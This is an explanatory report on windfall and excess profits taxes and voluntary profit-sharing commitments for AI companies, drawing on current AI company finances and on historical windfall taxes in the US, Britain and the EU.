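# Windfall taxes on AI profits and voluntary commitments to share them

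## What counts as a windfall, and what AI companies earn now

A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits that a government judges unusually large. Governments have imposed such taxes on manufacturers in wartime and on oil companies when prices jumped. A windfall from artificial intelligence is still mostly a future possibility. A few companies are spending very large sums on systems that could do much of the work people now do for pay, and if they succeed they could earn more than any company in history. Economists, legislators and some of the companies have already proposed ways to share that money if it comes.

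The alternative to a tax is a voluntary commitment, in which a company binds itself in advance to give away part of its profits or shares. One design is the Windfall Clause, a proposed contract under which an AI company would donate a rising percentage of any extremely large profits.

### Profit, normal return and rent

Profit is revenue minus costs, and the figure depends on which costs are counted. Operating profit is revenue minus wages, computing, depreciation and the other costs of running the business. Net profit also accounts for interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. Tax law defines taxable profit, which can differ greatly from both.

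None of these measures subtracts the cost of shareholders' money. Shareholders could have invested elsewhere, so they will put money into a company only if they expect a return that compensates them for waiting and for the risk. Economists call this the normal return, and they call any profit above it economic rent. Economic rent can come from a patent, a scarce resource, a lack of competitors or luck.

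An excess profits tax applies to profit above a defined benchmark, such as a normal return on capital or the company's own past average. "Windfall tax" is a looser term for any extra tax on profits judged unusually large. Windfall taxes are often one-offs, and governments often impose them after companies have earned the money. The two categories overlap, since a government can use an excess profits formula to calculate a one-off windfall tax.

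The distinction between normal return and rent matters because a tax on all profit can stop investments that a tax on rent alone would not. Suppose a project costs $100m, investors need a return of $10m a year to go ahead, and they expect it to earn $14m. The rent is $4m. A 40% tax on all profit takes $5.6m and leaves $8.4m, which is less than investors need, so nobody builds the project and the government collects nothing. A 40% tax on the rent alone takes $1.6m and leaves $12.4m, so the project goes ahead. It would go ahead even at 90%, because investors would still have $10.4m. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center, agree that taxing a true windfall from AI leaves the investment behind it intact, but they add that such windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system.

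One reason is risk. Suppose a venture costs $100m and has a one-in-five chance of paying back $600m, and otherwise pays back nothing. The average payback is $120m, so investors who want $110m on average will fund it. If it succeeds, it makes a profit of $500m on capital of $100m. Nearly all of that profit looks like rent, but most of it compensates investors for the four in five ventures that fail. A 40% tax on everything above a 10% return would take $196m and leave the successful venture with $404m. The average payback, including failures, would then drop to about $81m, and investors wouldn't fund the venture.

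A government could fix this by sharing losses at the same rate as gains. Each failed venture falls $110m short of a normal return, so the government would pay it 40% of that, or $44m. The average payback would then be $116m, and investors would be willing to invest again. In practice, governments seldom pay failed companies for their losses. They usually let a company deduct its losses from later profits, which helps only companies that survive long enough to make a profit.

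The timing of a tax also affects investment. If a government announces a tax before investors commit their money, they can account for it, and a badly designed tax stops projects. A tax introduced after a data centre is built cannot stop its construction, so even a crude tax on all profit can raise money once without losing the investment. That is much of its appeal to a finance minister. But it deters later investment if investors conclude that it will happen again. Suppose a less profitable project has an expected profit of $12m on $100m. Investors who see an even chance of a surprise 40% tax on all profit expect to lose $2.4m to it. That leaves them $9.6m, and they decide not to invest. How far real investors reason like this is an empirical question.

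### Who makes the money now

The companies that build the best-known AI models are losing money, while their suppliers are making large profits. The table shows results for five of these companies in their latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026 for Nvidia and on 30 September for the others.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10bn | –$10.9bn (adjusted) | –109% |
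| Anthropic | $17.0bn | –$0.6bn | –3% |
| Nvidia | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | 67% |
| Microsoft | $92.3bn | $45.9bn | 50% |
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | $40.6bn | 32% |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is not publicly listed, and its figures reach the public through journalists. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collects the press reports on the third quarter. Revenue rose by almost half in three months. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1bn to $10.9bn, but the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted loss excludes what OpenAI pays its staff in shares, which was another $2.6bn in the quarter, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5bn. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives an operating loss of $20.9bn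 on revenue of $13.1bn for 2025. Those numbers come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose more because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567m in the third. Anthropic attributes the swing mainly to $5.0bn of computing power rented on short terms, at a much higher price than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that, without share-based pay and the charitable charges, the company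 had an adjusted operating profit of roughly $2.5bn, a margin of 15%.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, but $94bn of this is an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the value of the notes it owed rose with the value of the company. The IPO price of $83 a share, reported in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), values Anthropic at $1.5tn, although its net loss alone would suggest that it was in deep trouble.

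That price is a bet on large future profits, a good part of them presumably rent. This complicates any later tax, because people who bought at $83 have already paid for the profits they hope to see. A surprise tax in 2032, say, would fall partly on them, while earlier shareholders who had sold by then would keep their gains. Some early shareholders' gains already appear in other companies' accounts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5bn in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That is a windfall in the everyday sense, but US income tax generally doesn't apply until the owner sells.

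Much of what AI developers spend becomes other companies' revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34bn total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and one of its shareholders. Nvidia is further up the supply chain and designs the chips that most AI data centres use. It reported net income of $65.3bn for its latest quarter, about double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia outsources manufacturing and needs little capital relative to its profit, so most of that profit is probably economic rent. Its accounts don't show how much is compensation for early bets that could have failed.

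Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, are harder to classify because they earn a lot from AI but already earned a lot before it. Microsoft's net income was $36.6bn, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and sales of its Azure cloud service grew by 48% in a year. Alphabet's cloud division tripled its operating profit to $11.1bn, but that is still little more than a quarter of the company's total, and Google Search remains by far the company's largest source of revenue. Neither company reports its AI profit separately.

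Alphabet's quarter also shows how much the result of a windfall tax can depend on which measure of profit is taxed. Its operating profit rose by 30%, while its net income fell by 24%, to $26.5bn. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) shows that the fall in net income came mostly from Alphabet's shareholdings, which lost $8.7bn after gaining $10.7bn a year before.

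Competition may keep AI developers' excess profits small. According to figures Nolan cites, price cuts and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600m of revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. If this continues, customers will receive much of the gain from AI through cheap services, leaving little excess profit to tax or donate.

### What the profitable companies pay in tax

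The US federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The profitable technology companies pay rates far below 21%. The table below shows each company's effective rate, meaning its federal tax as a share of its US profit, and the value of its tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali takes both figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group. The last two columns show each company's profit and tax, calculated from those figures on the assumption that a tax break is the gap between 21% of US profit and the tax a company actually owed.

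| Company | Effective federal rate | Tax breaks, 2025 | Implied US profit | Implied federal tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7.9% | $18.4bn | $140bn | $11.1bn |
| Microsoft | 2.4% | $18.7bn | $101bn | $2.4bn |
| Amazon | 1.4% | $17.4bn | $89bn | $1.2bn |
| Meta | 3.6% | $13.7bn | $79bn | $2.8bn |

Together the four made about $410bn in the United States and owed a little over 4% of it in tax. Nvidia received another $6.8bn in tax breaks.

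A big part of the explanation is the immediate write-off. A company that buys equipment normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit gradually, as the equipment ages. A tax law Congress passed in 2025 lets it deduct the whole cost at once. If a company spends $100bn on servers and spreads the cost evenly over five years, it deducts $20bn a year. If it instead deducts the full $100bn in the first year, its tax bill is $16.8bn lower that year and $4.2bn higher in each of the next four, when it has nothing left to deduct. The law therefore only postpones the tax, but a company that spends more every year can keep postponing it, because each year's new write-off is larger than the last.

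AI spending has been growing in this way. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects it to approach $600bn in the United States in 2026. Budget forecasters found that corporate tax payments were down 25%, or $96bn, after a 15% fall the year before. Microsoft put its current tax bill at $2.5bn, down from $14.1bn a year earlier, even though its income rose sharply. Faler also lists causes besides AI spending. Companies have finished paying a one-time charge on overseas profits that dates from 2017, and tariff refunds make the figures harder to interpret. The Treasury also loosened a minimum tax on large companies, and Meta said that change alone had saved it billions.

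Critics see a giveaway. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy told Faler that the idea that companies are building because of the tax law "doesn't pass the laugh test". Economic theory offers a kinder reading, since an immediate write-off turns an ordinary profits tax into something close to a tax on rent. A company that spends $100m saves $21m in tax straight away, so its owners really put up $79m. If the project pays back $110m a year later, the government takes 21% and the owners keep $86.9m, exactly 10% more than they put in. A project that earns only the normal return therefore bears no tax in effect, and the government gains only from those that do better. (If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, it comes out with a subsidy.)

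Both views can be right. A data centre that earns large rents would exist with or without the write-off, as Gardner argues, and the Treasury should still collect its share of those rents eventually, though the theory doesn't specify when. Collecting tax from the developers will take longer still, because the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic run up now will reduce their taxable profits later. Gordon and Patel warn that substantial revenue from a windfall profits tax may be years away.

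### From wages to profits

Light taxes on profit become a bigger problem if profit makes up more of a country's income. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly payroll and income taxes, according to work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that Ramzanali cites. A worker who earns $100,000 might yield $30,000 in tax, counting what both employer and employee pay. If an AI system takes over the job and, for simplicity, costs almost nothing to run, the employer's profit rises by the full $100,000. The government then receives $21,000 at the official US rate, or about $4,000 at the rate the four companies above paid. Shareholders may owe further tax when they collect dividends or sell their shares, though perhaps only after many years. If the profit goes to an AI company in another country, the worker's own government may receive nothing.

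Finance ministries outside the United States have most reason to fear that last case. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, total tax revenue stays roughly flat on the most favourable assumptions and falls by as much as 15% on the least favourable. Once they include modest support for people who lose their jobs, the worst result is a 28% decline. They also count the loss that occurs when AI's benefits reach people as lower prices or free services, which create no income to tax. They present the numbers as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast.

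The outlook for the United States is less bleak. Gordon and Patel describe a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. Official projections put federal debt at 175% of national output in 2056, up from 101% today, and AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. Oddly, the largest improvement comes in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to a wealthy few. These results don't necessarily contradict the simulation for the average OECD country, which tracks revenue in a country that may import its AI rather than debt in the country where the leading companies have their headquarters.

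Even in the American case, most of the new capital income escapes tax. If the government taxed it at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level. Gordon and Patel conclude that Congress would do better to tax all capital income more effectively than to single out AI. Their argument is a problem for windfall taxes in particular, because if AI mainly reduces wage bills at thousands of ordinary employers, a tax on the excess profits of a few developers will miss most of the money. It would reach a large share only if the developers captured the gains.

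### An imaginary company

We can compare the proposals on equal terms by applying each to an imaginary company that does earn windfall profits. Suppose gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, is $120tn. In an ordinary year the company is very profitable by today's standards, and in an extreme year its profit equals 2% of GWP.

| | Ordinary year | Extreme year |
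|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500bn | $6tn |
| Profit before tax | $200bn | $2.4tn |
| Invested capital | $600bn | $4tn |
| Profit as a share of capital | 33% | 60% |
| Profit as a share of GWP | 0.17% | 2% |
| Profit above a 10% normal return | $140bn | $2tn |

In the ordinary year, the company's stock market value is $4tn, and its profit averaged $100bn over the previous four years. A tax on profit above that average would therefore treat $100bn of the $200bn as excess, while a tax on profit above a 10% return on capital would treat $140bn as excess.

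The ordinary year is easy to imagine, since four quarters like Nvidia's latest would bring in revenue of $463bn and an operating profit of $310bn. The extreme year would bring nearly eight times that profit, and no company has come anywhere near it. The argument that large profits reward investors for risk is also weakest in that year. Investors who put $600bn into an uncertain venture can plausibly say that a good part of a $140bn surplus compensates them for the chance of losing everything, but it is much harder to say that of $2tn in a single year.

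## What past windfall taxes raised and what they did to investment

No company has come near the profits of that extreme year, but governments have taxed smaller windfalls many times. The United States taxed excess profits during both world wars, and from 1980 to 1988 it taxed the gains that oil producers made from higher prices. Britain imposed a one-off tax on its privatised utilities in 1997. In 2022, the European Union and Britain taxed energy companies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up prices.

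The revenue from these taxes is much easier to measure than their effect on investment. Windfalls tend to come from wars and price shocks, which change investment anyway, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the tax. A causal estimate needs a comparison group, such as similar oil wells that faced different tax rates in the same month. Economists have produced such estimates for taxes on oil production, but the evidence on the other taxes consists of before-and-after figures and argument.

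### Excess profits taxes in wartime

Early in the First World War, 22 countries adopted some form of excess profits tax. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), a study for the International Monetary Fund, describes two ways of deciding how much profit was excessive. Some governments allowed each company a fixed return on its capital, often 6% to 8%, and taxed anything above it. Others taxed the increase over the company's average profit before the war. A highly profitable company that had been just as profitable in peacetime would therefore owe tax under the first method but not the second.

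The United States has measured windfalls against both a company's capital and its past profits. Under a 1918 law, each company calculated two taxes and paid the larger. The excess profits tax exempted $3,000 plus 8% of capital, and applied rates of 30% and 65% to the rest. The war profits tax took 80% of any profit above the company's average for 1911 to 1913. Companies could add to that average 10% of any capital they had put in since, so growth from new investment didn't automatically count as a windfall. Congress revived the design in 1940, but companies then paid the smaller of the two taxes. Rates ranged from 30% to 95%.

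The choice of benchmark could matter more than the rate. Suppose a company has $10m of capital, the same as before the war, and its annual profit has risen from $2m to $2.5m. About $1.7m of that profit is excess when measured against the company's capital, but only $0.5m is when measured against its earlier profit. The 1918 law would have taxed the larger amount and the 1940 law the smaller.

These taxes raised a lot of money. In 1943 the American tax brought in about 22% of federal receipts, or 2.2% of national output. Britain's tax, at a rate of 80%, supplied 32% of government revenue in 1918. Governments changed the rates and rules so often that it is hard to compare receipts with forecasts, but Hebous and colleagues consider the taxes generally successful, both in raising revenue and in how they were administered.

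Taxes in wartime Britain absorbed roughly two-thirds of the increase in companies' average return on equity, and shareholders still did better than in peacetime. The pre-tax return rose from about 10% before the war to 26% during it, while the after-tax return rose from just under 10% to about 15%. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much companies would have earned or invested without the tax. Governments at war were also placing enormous orders and rationing materials, so investment could have risen or fallen for reasons other than the tax.

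Governments that tried to tax only the companies profiting from the war, such as munitions makers, found it very hard to separate them from other companies. As money moved from one business to the next, high profits spread through the economy, and governments extended the taxes to more businesses.

### The 1980 tax on American oil

From 1971, the US government held the price of most domestic oil below the world price. By 1979 American producers received about $14 a barrel on average, while the world price was around $24. President Carter began to lift the controls that year, and officials estimated that this would add more than $400bn to oil industry profits by 1990. Congress wanted a share of the gain for the public, and in April 1980 it passed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax.

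Despite its name, the crude oil windfall profit tax was a tax on the price of oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, producers owed a percentage of the gap between each barrel's selling price and a base price, which Congress had derived from the old price controls and which rose with inflation. For most oil from fields already producing before 1979, the rate was 70% for the big integrated oil companies and 50% for independent producers. Newly discovered oil was taxed at 30%, a rate that later fell to 22.5%.

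In 1980 the average world price was $32.37 and the average base price for older oil was $12.81. A big company that sold at the world price therefore owed 70% of the $19.56 difference, or $13.69 a barrel. It owed the same amount whether the barrel had cost $5 or $17 to produce, so the tax took half the profit in the first case and 89% in the second. The only link to profit was a cap, which limited the tax to 90% of the net income from each barrel.

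Economists call this kind of tax an excise, which is a tax on the sale of a product, such as tobacco. Unlike a tax on economic rent, an excise adds to the cost of every barrel, so companies produce less. The cap softened the effect by leaving producers some profit, but they could still gain by keeping oil in the ground until the tax expired. They couldn't pass the cost on to refiners, because refiners could buy imported oil, which was exempt.

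The revenue fell far short of the forecast, and by 1987 there was almost nothing left to collect.

| Fiscal year | Forecast | Actual | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $21.0bn | $16.9bn | 81% |
| 1983 | $35.1bn | $15.7bn | 45% |
| 1985 | $39.5bn | $5.1bn | 13% |
| 1987 | $52.5bn | $0.02bn | 0% |
| Total, 1980–90 | $392.9bn | $80.1bn | 20% |

The forecasters had assumed oil prices would keep rising. Instead they fell, while inflation pushed the base price up. By 1988 the world price averaged $13.25, below the $19.54 base price for most older oil, so there was no windfall to tax. Domestic production also declined, and Congress had cut some of the rates.

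Even the $80bn overstates what the government gained. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the Treasury lost about $37bn in income tax. It also collected some of the tax on oil from its own land, in effect paying itself. The net gain was about $38bn, or 17% of the $223bn originally forecast. (The evaluation's summary puts the net forecast at $175bn.)

Simulations by the Congressional Research Service imply that the tax reduced American oil output by between 1.2% and 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. The result depends on how strongly producers are assumed to respond to price. Earlier studies disagreed about this, so the Service tried three assumptions. The evaluation's summary gives a maximum reduction of 8.0%, but that doesn't fit the number of barrels it lists.

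*Taxes and US Oil Production* (Rao 2018) replaced the assumptions with a causal estimate, using monthly data on about 140,000 California oil wells. The tax rate depended on a well's age, its output and the type of oil, so Rao could compare production changes at wells taxed at different rates at the same time. When the after-tax price fell by 10%, existing wells produced roughly 3% to 4% less. Most of the reduction came from wells that stayed open but pumped more slowly. Few wells closed, and companies didn't noticeably shift production to wells with lower taxes. If producers elsewhere responded like those in California, the tax reduced national output by about 2%.

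That figure leaves out exploration, where a tax could do more lasting damage. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 changes to oil production taxes around the world between 2000 and 2019, comparing the same companies' activities in countries that changed their taxes and countries that didn't. Each additional percentage point of tax reduced spending on exploration by 2.6%, and companies discovered less oil as a result. These weren't windfall taxes, but like the 1980 tax they applied to production or revenue, without deducting most costs.

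Ahlvik and colleagues, unlike Rao, found no effect on output from existing conventional wells. This may be because producers in 1980 knew their tax was due to expire and so had a reason to delay production, whereas most of the later tax changes lasted. For the same reason, Rao treats the California estimate as an upper bound on the effect of a permanent tax.

The 1980 tax was also hard to administer. Anyone with a stake in a well counted as an oil producer and was liable, which brought in about a million people and organisations, and companies had to sort every barrel into the right category. They still had to do this paperwork after 1986, when the tax was raising almost nothing. Congress repealed it in August 1988, partly for that reason and partly because it had increased dependence on imported oil.

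But the tax helped end price controls, which many in Congress would otherwise have kept. The Congressional Research Service concludes that lifting the controls and taxing oil probably distorted the market less than keeping the controls would have.

### Britain's one-off tax on privatised utilities

Between 1984 and 1996, Conservative governments in Britain sold state-owned companies, including the water, gas and electricity utilities, to private investors. Many had to hold their prices for a fixed period, usually four years, so they could raise profits only by becoming more efficient. They became more efficient and made large profits. Labour argued that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply, and after winning the 1997 election it imposed a one-off windfall tax on 32 of them.

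The tax put a price on the discount that investors had received. The government took a company's average annual profit over its first four years in private hands and multiplied it by 9 to estimate what the company should have sold for. It then subtracted the flotation value, which is what the company was worth at the price investors actually paid, and charged 23% of the difference:

*Tax = 23% × (9 × average annual profit – flotation value)*

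Suppose investors paid £900m for a company that went on to earn £150m a year. The formula values it at 9 times those earnings, or £1,350m, so the discount is £450m and the tax is £103.5m. The multiple of 9 was the lowest average ratio of share price to earnings among the companies involved. A higher multiple would have produced a larger bill.

The US Supreme Court later ruled that this was in effect an excess profits tax. PPL, an American company, owned a quarter of South Western Electricity, which had paid £90.4m. PPL wanted to subtract its share from its US tax bill. American law allows this for foreign taxes on profit but not for foreign taxes on a company's value. The judgment, which appears in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Holds U.K. Windfall Tax Is Creditable* (2013), rearranges the formula. Dividing the flotation value by 9 gives the annual profit a company could earn before it owed anything.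 In the example, this is £100m a year, or £400m over four years. The company earned £600m, so its excess profit was £200m, and the £103.5m tax was just over half of that. For most of the companies, the exact rate was 51.71%.

The judges unanimously sided with PPL. The ruling meant that American tax revenue would cover part of the cost of a British windfall tax.

By the same algebra, each extra pound of profit added about £2.39 to the tax bill of one company that had been private for only 316 days, because the formula scaled its profit up to a full year and then multiplied it by 9. A tax like that on future profits would leave the company better off earning less. The 1997 tax couldn't change what the company did, because it applied to profits already earned.

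Companies also couldn't avoid the tax, because it was based on the price investors had paid and the profits of the first four years after privatisation, both already on record. Cancelling future projects or moving future profits abroad would not have changed what a company owed. The law named the privatisations it covered and applied to companies that existed on 2 July 1997, including those formed when a privatised company had split up.

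This also made the revenue easy to predict. The government expected £5.2bn, according to the Institute for Government. *Labour and business taxes* (Bond, Klemm and Simpson, 2001), an Institute for Fiscal Studies briefing, reports that the tax raised around £5.2bn in two instalments.

The tax was less successful at reaching the people who had gained. Many investors had bought shares at the discounted price and soon sold them at a profit. Bond and colleagues point out that the cost fell on whoever owned the shares when the market learned the tax was coming. Labour also arguably taxed the wrong thing. With prices fixed, the companies that had improved most could face the largest bills, even if the improvement owed more to their managers than to a cheap sale.

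There is no causal estimate of the tax's effect on investment. When the tax was introduced, Chennells argued in *The windfall tax* that taxing past profits should do no harm as long as companies believe the government won't do it again. Bond and colleagues noted in 2001 that the government had kept its word and resisted imposing a similar tax on banks or North Sea oil producers. In 2002 the same government introduced an additional 10% charge on North Sea profits, though this was a continuing tax rather than a one-off levy on past gains.

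### The European Union's solidarity contribution

Wholesale gas in the EU cost an average of €23 per megawatt-hour from 2018 to 2021, and €123 in 2022. In October 2022 the EU required each member state to impose a "solidarity contribution", a tax on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies, unless the state had an equivalent tax of its own.

The EU defined a company's surplus as any taxable profit more than 20% above its average annual taxable profit from 2018 to 2021. Governments had to tax that surplus at 33% or more, for 2022, 2023 or both.

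Suppose two refiners each made a profit of €200m in 2022. One had averaged €100m a year, so its threshold was €120m and it owed 33% of €80m, or €26.4m. The other had averaged €180m, so its threshold was €216m and it owed nothing. This method taxes companies whose profits have jumped, which suits a tax on a sudden price shock, but it misses companies that were making excess profits before the shock.

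The EU formula could also treat recovery or growth as a windfall. Its four-year average included 2020, when the pandemic depressed demand for oil, so companies that did badly that year had a lower threshold. A company that doubled its profit by doubling its investment would also owe tax. The American war profits tax of 1918 had at least partly allowed for new capital, but the EU formula did not.

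The revenue slightly exceeded the original estimate of €25bn. The European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025) puts collections at €26.2bn by the end of June 2024, with €28.7bn expected in total. These figures include equivalent national taxes, which eight countries chose to use. Poland, Italy and the Netherlands collected more than 70% of the money, while several countries had no companies to tax or collected nothing.

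Governments used most of the revenue to help households and businesses with their energy bills. That support cost about €340bn over two years, so the tax paid for roughly 8% of it. The Commission says the tax was never supposed to cover the whole cost. Its evaluation doesn't examine investment, and comparing investment before and after the tax would reveal little about the tax's effect, because energy prices fell sharply in 2023 and reduced profits anyway.

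### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

Britain's windfall tax, the Energy Profits Levy, started in May 2022. It took 25% of all profit from extracting oil and gas in the UK, not just profit above a benchmark, and came on top of existing taxes. The government planned to end it by December 2025.

To protect investment, the government let companies immediately deduct 180% of the cost of new projects. A company that spent £100m could subtract £180m from its taxable profit and save £45m in levy, if its existing fields made enough profit. If the new field started producing after 2025, its profits would not be subject to the levy. Hebous and colleagues warn that temporary taxes can encourage wasteful investment because companies deduct their costs at a high rate and later pay tax on the income at a lower rate.

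The levy was due to end in 2025, but successive governments extended it to March 2030 and raised the rate to 38%, according to the BBC explainer *What is the windfall tax on oil and gas companies?*. A company that invested in 2022 on the original terms could now owe 38% on profits it had expected to be free of the levy.

The revenue has been hard to predict. The government expected about £5bn in the first 12 months. In a letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), an energy minister put the total at £12bn by April 2026, or about £3bn a year on average, even though the rate had risen by half. The official forecast in March 2025 was a further £10.8bn over five years, according to the Treasury minister Murray's answer to Parliament, *Energy* (2025). By November it was £8.5bn over six years, according to his successor Tomlinson in *Offshore Industry* (2025).

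The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Oil and gas revenues* shows that most of its forecasts for total oil and gas revenue in 2022–23 and 2023–24 were, by contrast, too low, because they didn't anticipate such high prices or the levy itself. RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026) reports levy receipts of £762m for July 2026, down from £928m in July 2025 but up from January because oil prices rose.

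The oil industry says the levy has reduced investment and jobs. Bloomberg's *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry* (2025) reported that the government rejected those complaints in November 2025, when it decided to keep the levy until 2030. RSM UK, an accounting firm, blames the past year's decline in revenue on high taxes and restrictions on new drilling licences. Its judgement rests on a before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the effect of the levy from the effects of the licensing rules and the long decline of the North Sea's oil fields.

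The levy will end early if oil and gas prices stay below set levels for six months. In the spring of 2026, official forecasters expected this to happen by September 2027. Draft legislation described by HMRC (2026), the British tax authority, would replace the levy with a permanent 35% tax on revenue from unusually high prices. Its thresholds for 2026–27 are $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas, according to LexisNexis' *Oil and gas taxation*. If oil sold for $110 a barrel, a producer would owe 35% of the $20 above the threshold, or $7 a barrel.

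Britain is therefore moving from a tax on profit to a tax on price, like the one the United States introduced in 1980. The new tax also ignores production costs, but it should do less damage. A big American producer in 1980 kept less than $19 of a $32 barrel. A British producer will keep at least $90, before other taxes, of any barrel that sells for more than that, so oil that is worth pumping at $90 will still be worth pumping when the price is higher. The tax could still discourage some exploration, because companies that risk money on finding oil count on occasional years of very high prices.

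### Why some taxes worked better than others

The British government could predict its revenue in 1997 because it already knew every number in the formula. The 1980 US forecast depended on the price of oil over the next decade, and almost all the expected revenue disappeared when the price fell. A tax meant to take a share of windfalls should raise nothing when there aren't any, but the shortfall is a serious problem for a government that has already promised to spend the money.

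The causal evidence of harm comes from taxes on price or production, which reduced output from existing wells in California and exploration around the world. The wartime taxes show that a tax on profit above the normal return can raise large sums. Such a tax should also do less damage, but the case for that rests mainly on theory because nobody has measured how the excess profits taxes described here affected investment.

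Companies also need to believe a government when it says how long a tax will last. Britain collected its 1997 tax in two instalments and then stopped. The Energy Profits Levy began with a fixed end date too, but the government moved the date and raised the rate, which gives investors reason to doubt that the next tax described as temporary will be.

Governments face a trade-off between taxing the people who profited and preventing avoidance. Companies could not avoid the 1997 tax because it came years after the profits, but by then many of the investors who had gained most had sold their shares. The EU began taxing profits in the year companies earned them, so it probably reached more of the shareholders who benefited. But it announced the tax before 2023 began, which gave companies time to shift some of that year's profit elsewhere.

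## An excess profits tax on AI companies

Most proposals to tax the excess profits of AI companies are only a sentence or two long. They seldom include a rate or a definition of which companies would pay, and some leave open whether to tax profit or revenue. Those choices determine how much money the tax would raise and how much investment it would prevent.

### The proposals

In June 2024, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) opposed a special tax on AI in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*. They suggested that countries instead consider "a supplemental tax on excess profits from monopoly rents", which could apply to any company with large enough profits, whether or not it works on AI.

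A tax on AI services and a tax on AI companies' excess profits have different effects. Suppose an employer can pay a worker $52,000 a year to do a job or buy an AI service that does it for $50,000. A 10% tax on AI services raises the price of the service to $55,000, so the employer keeps the worker even though the service was cheaper before the tax. A tax on the seller's excess profits needn't change the price, because if $50,000 was the most profitable price before the tax, it still is afterwards.

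Brollo and colleagues also doubt that a special tax would work in practice. Tax law sorts equipment by features such as how long it lasts, not by whether it replaces workers, so companies could relabel their assets. They could also run their AI from another country. An IMF blog post about the paper, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), adds that a chatbot can't pay tax, so people would bear the cost.

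In the economists' own simulations, a temporary tax on automation made people better off when losing a job was costly enough. They also accept that the case for taxing AI grows stronger if it disrupts work more than past automation did. The paper gives its authors' views, not the IMF's official position. One of them, Ruud de Mooij, told The National (2024) that the measures were "options that countries can explore".

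Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, also oppose AI-specific taxes. They would rather tax "digital-era rents", which presumably include the profits of a dominant search engine, app store or AI developer. Hebous led the IMF study of wartime excess profits taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) likewise want governments to tax rents and leave the normal return untaxed.

In an article reprinted in Arab News as *Governing AI for the public interest*, the economists Mazzucato and Valletti (2025) single out AI and call for a "digital windfall tax" to help pay for open-source AI and public innovation. They regard the internet as a shared resource and argue that AI platforms owe their windfall to data taken from it. They don't give a rate or a threshold, or say whether the tax would fall on profit or revenue.

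Mazzucato was more specific in a later article with Fausto Gernone about paying for the arts. Its central paragraph, reproduced in an online discussion of a post by Davriellelouna, *AI Should Help Fund Creative Labor*, proposes a levy on the gross revenues of the largest AI providers. A 3% levy would have cost OpenAI $300m in its latest quarter, while an excess profits tax would have cost it nothing because it was making a loss.

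Another argument for sharing AI's gains is that taxpayers funded much of the early research. Ramzanali makes this argument and believes AI has almost certainly cost the US government more than it has contributed. But a tax on profit would recover that money only roughly, because a company's profit may have little to do with how much public research it used. Mazzucato (2026), in a book excerpt in *Fortune*, suggests that publicly funded institutions could keep a stake in what they help create, through shares, licences or ownership of data.

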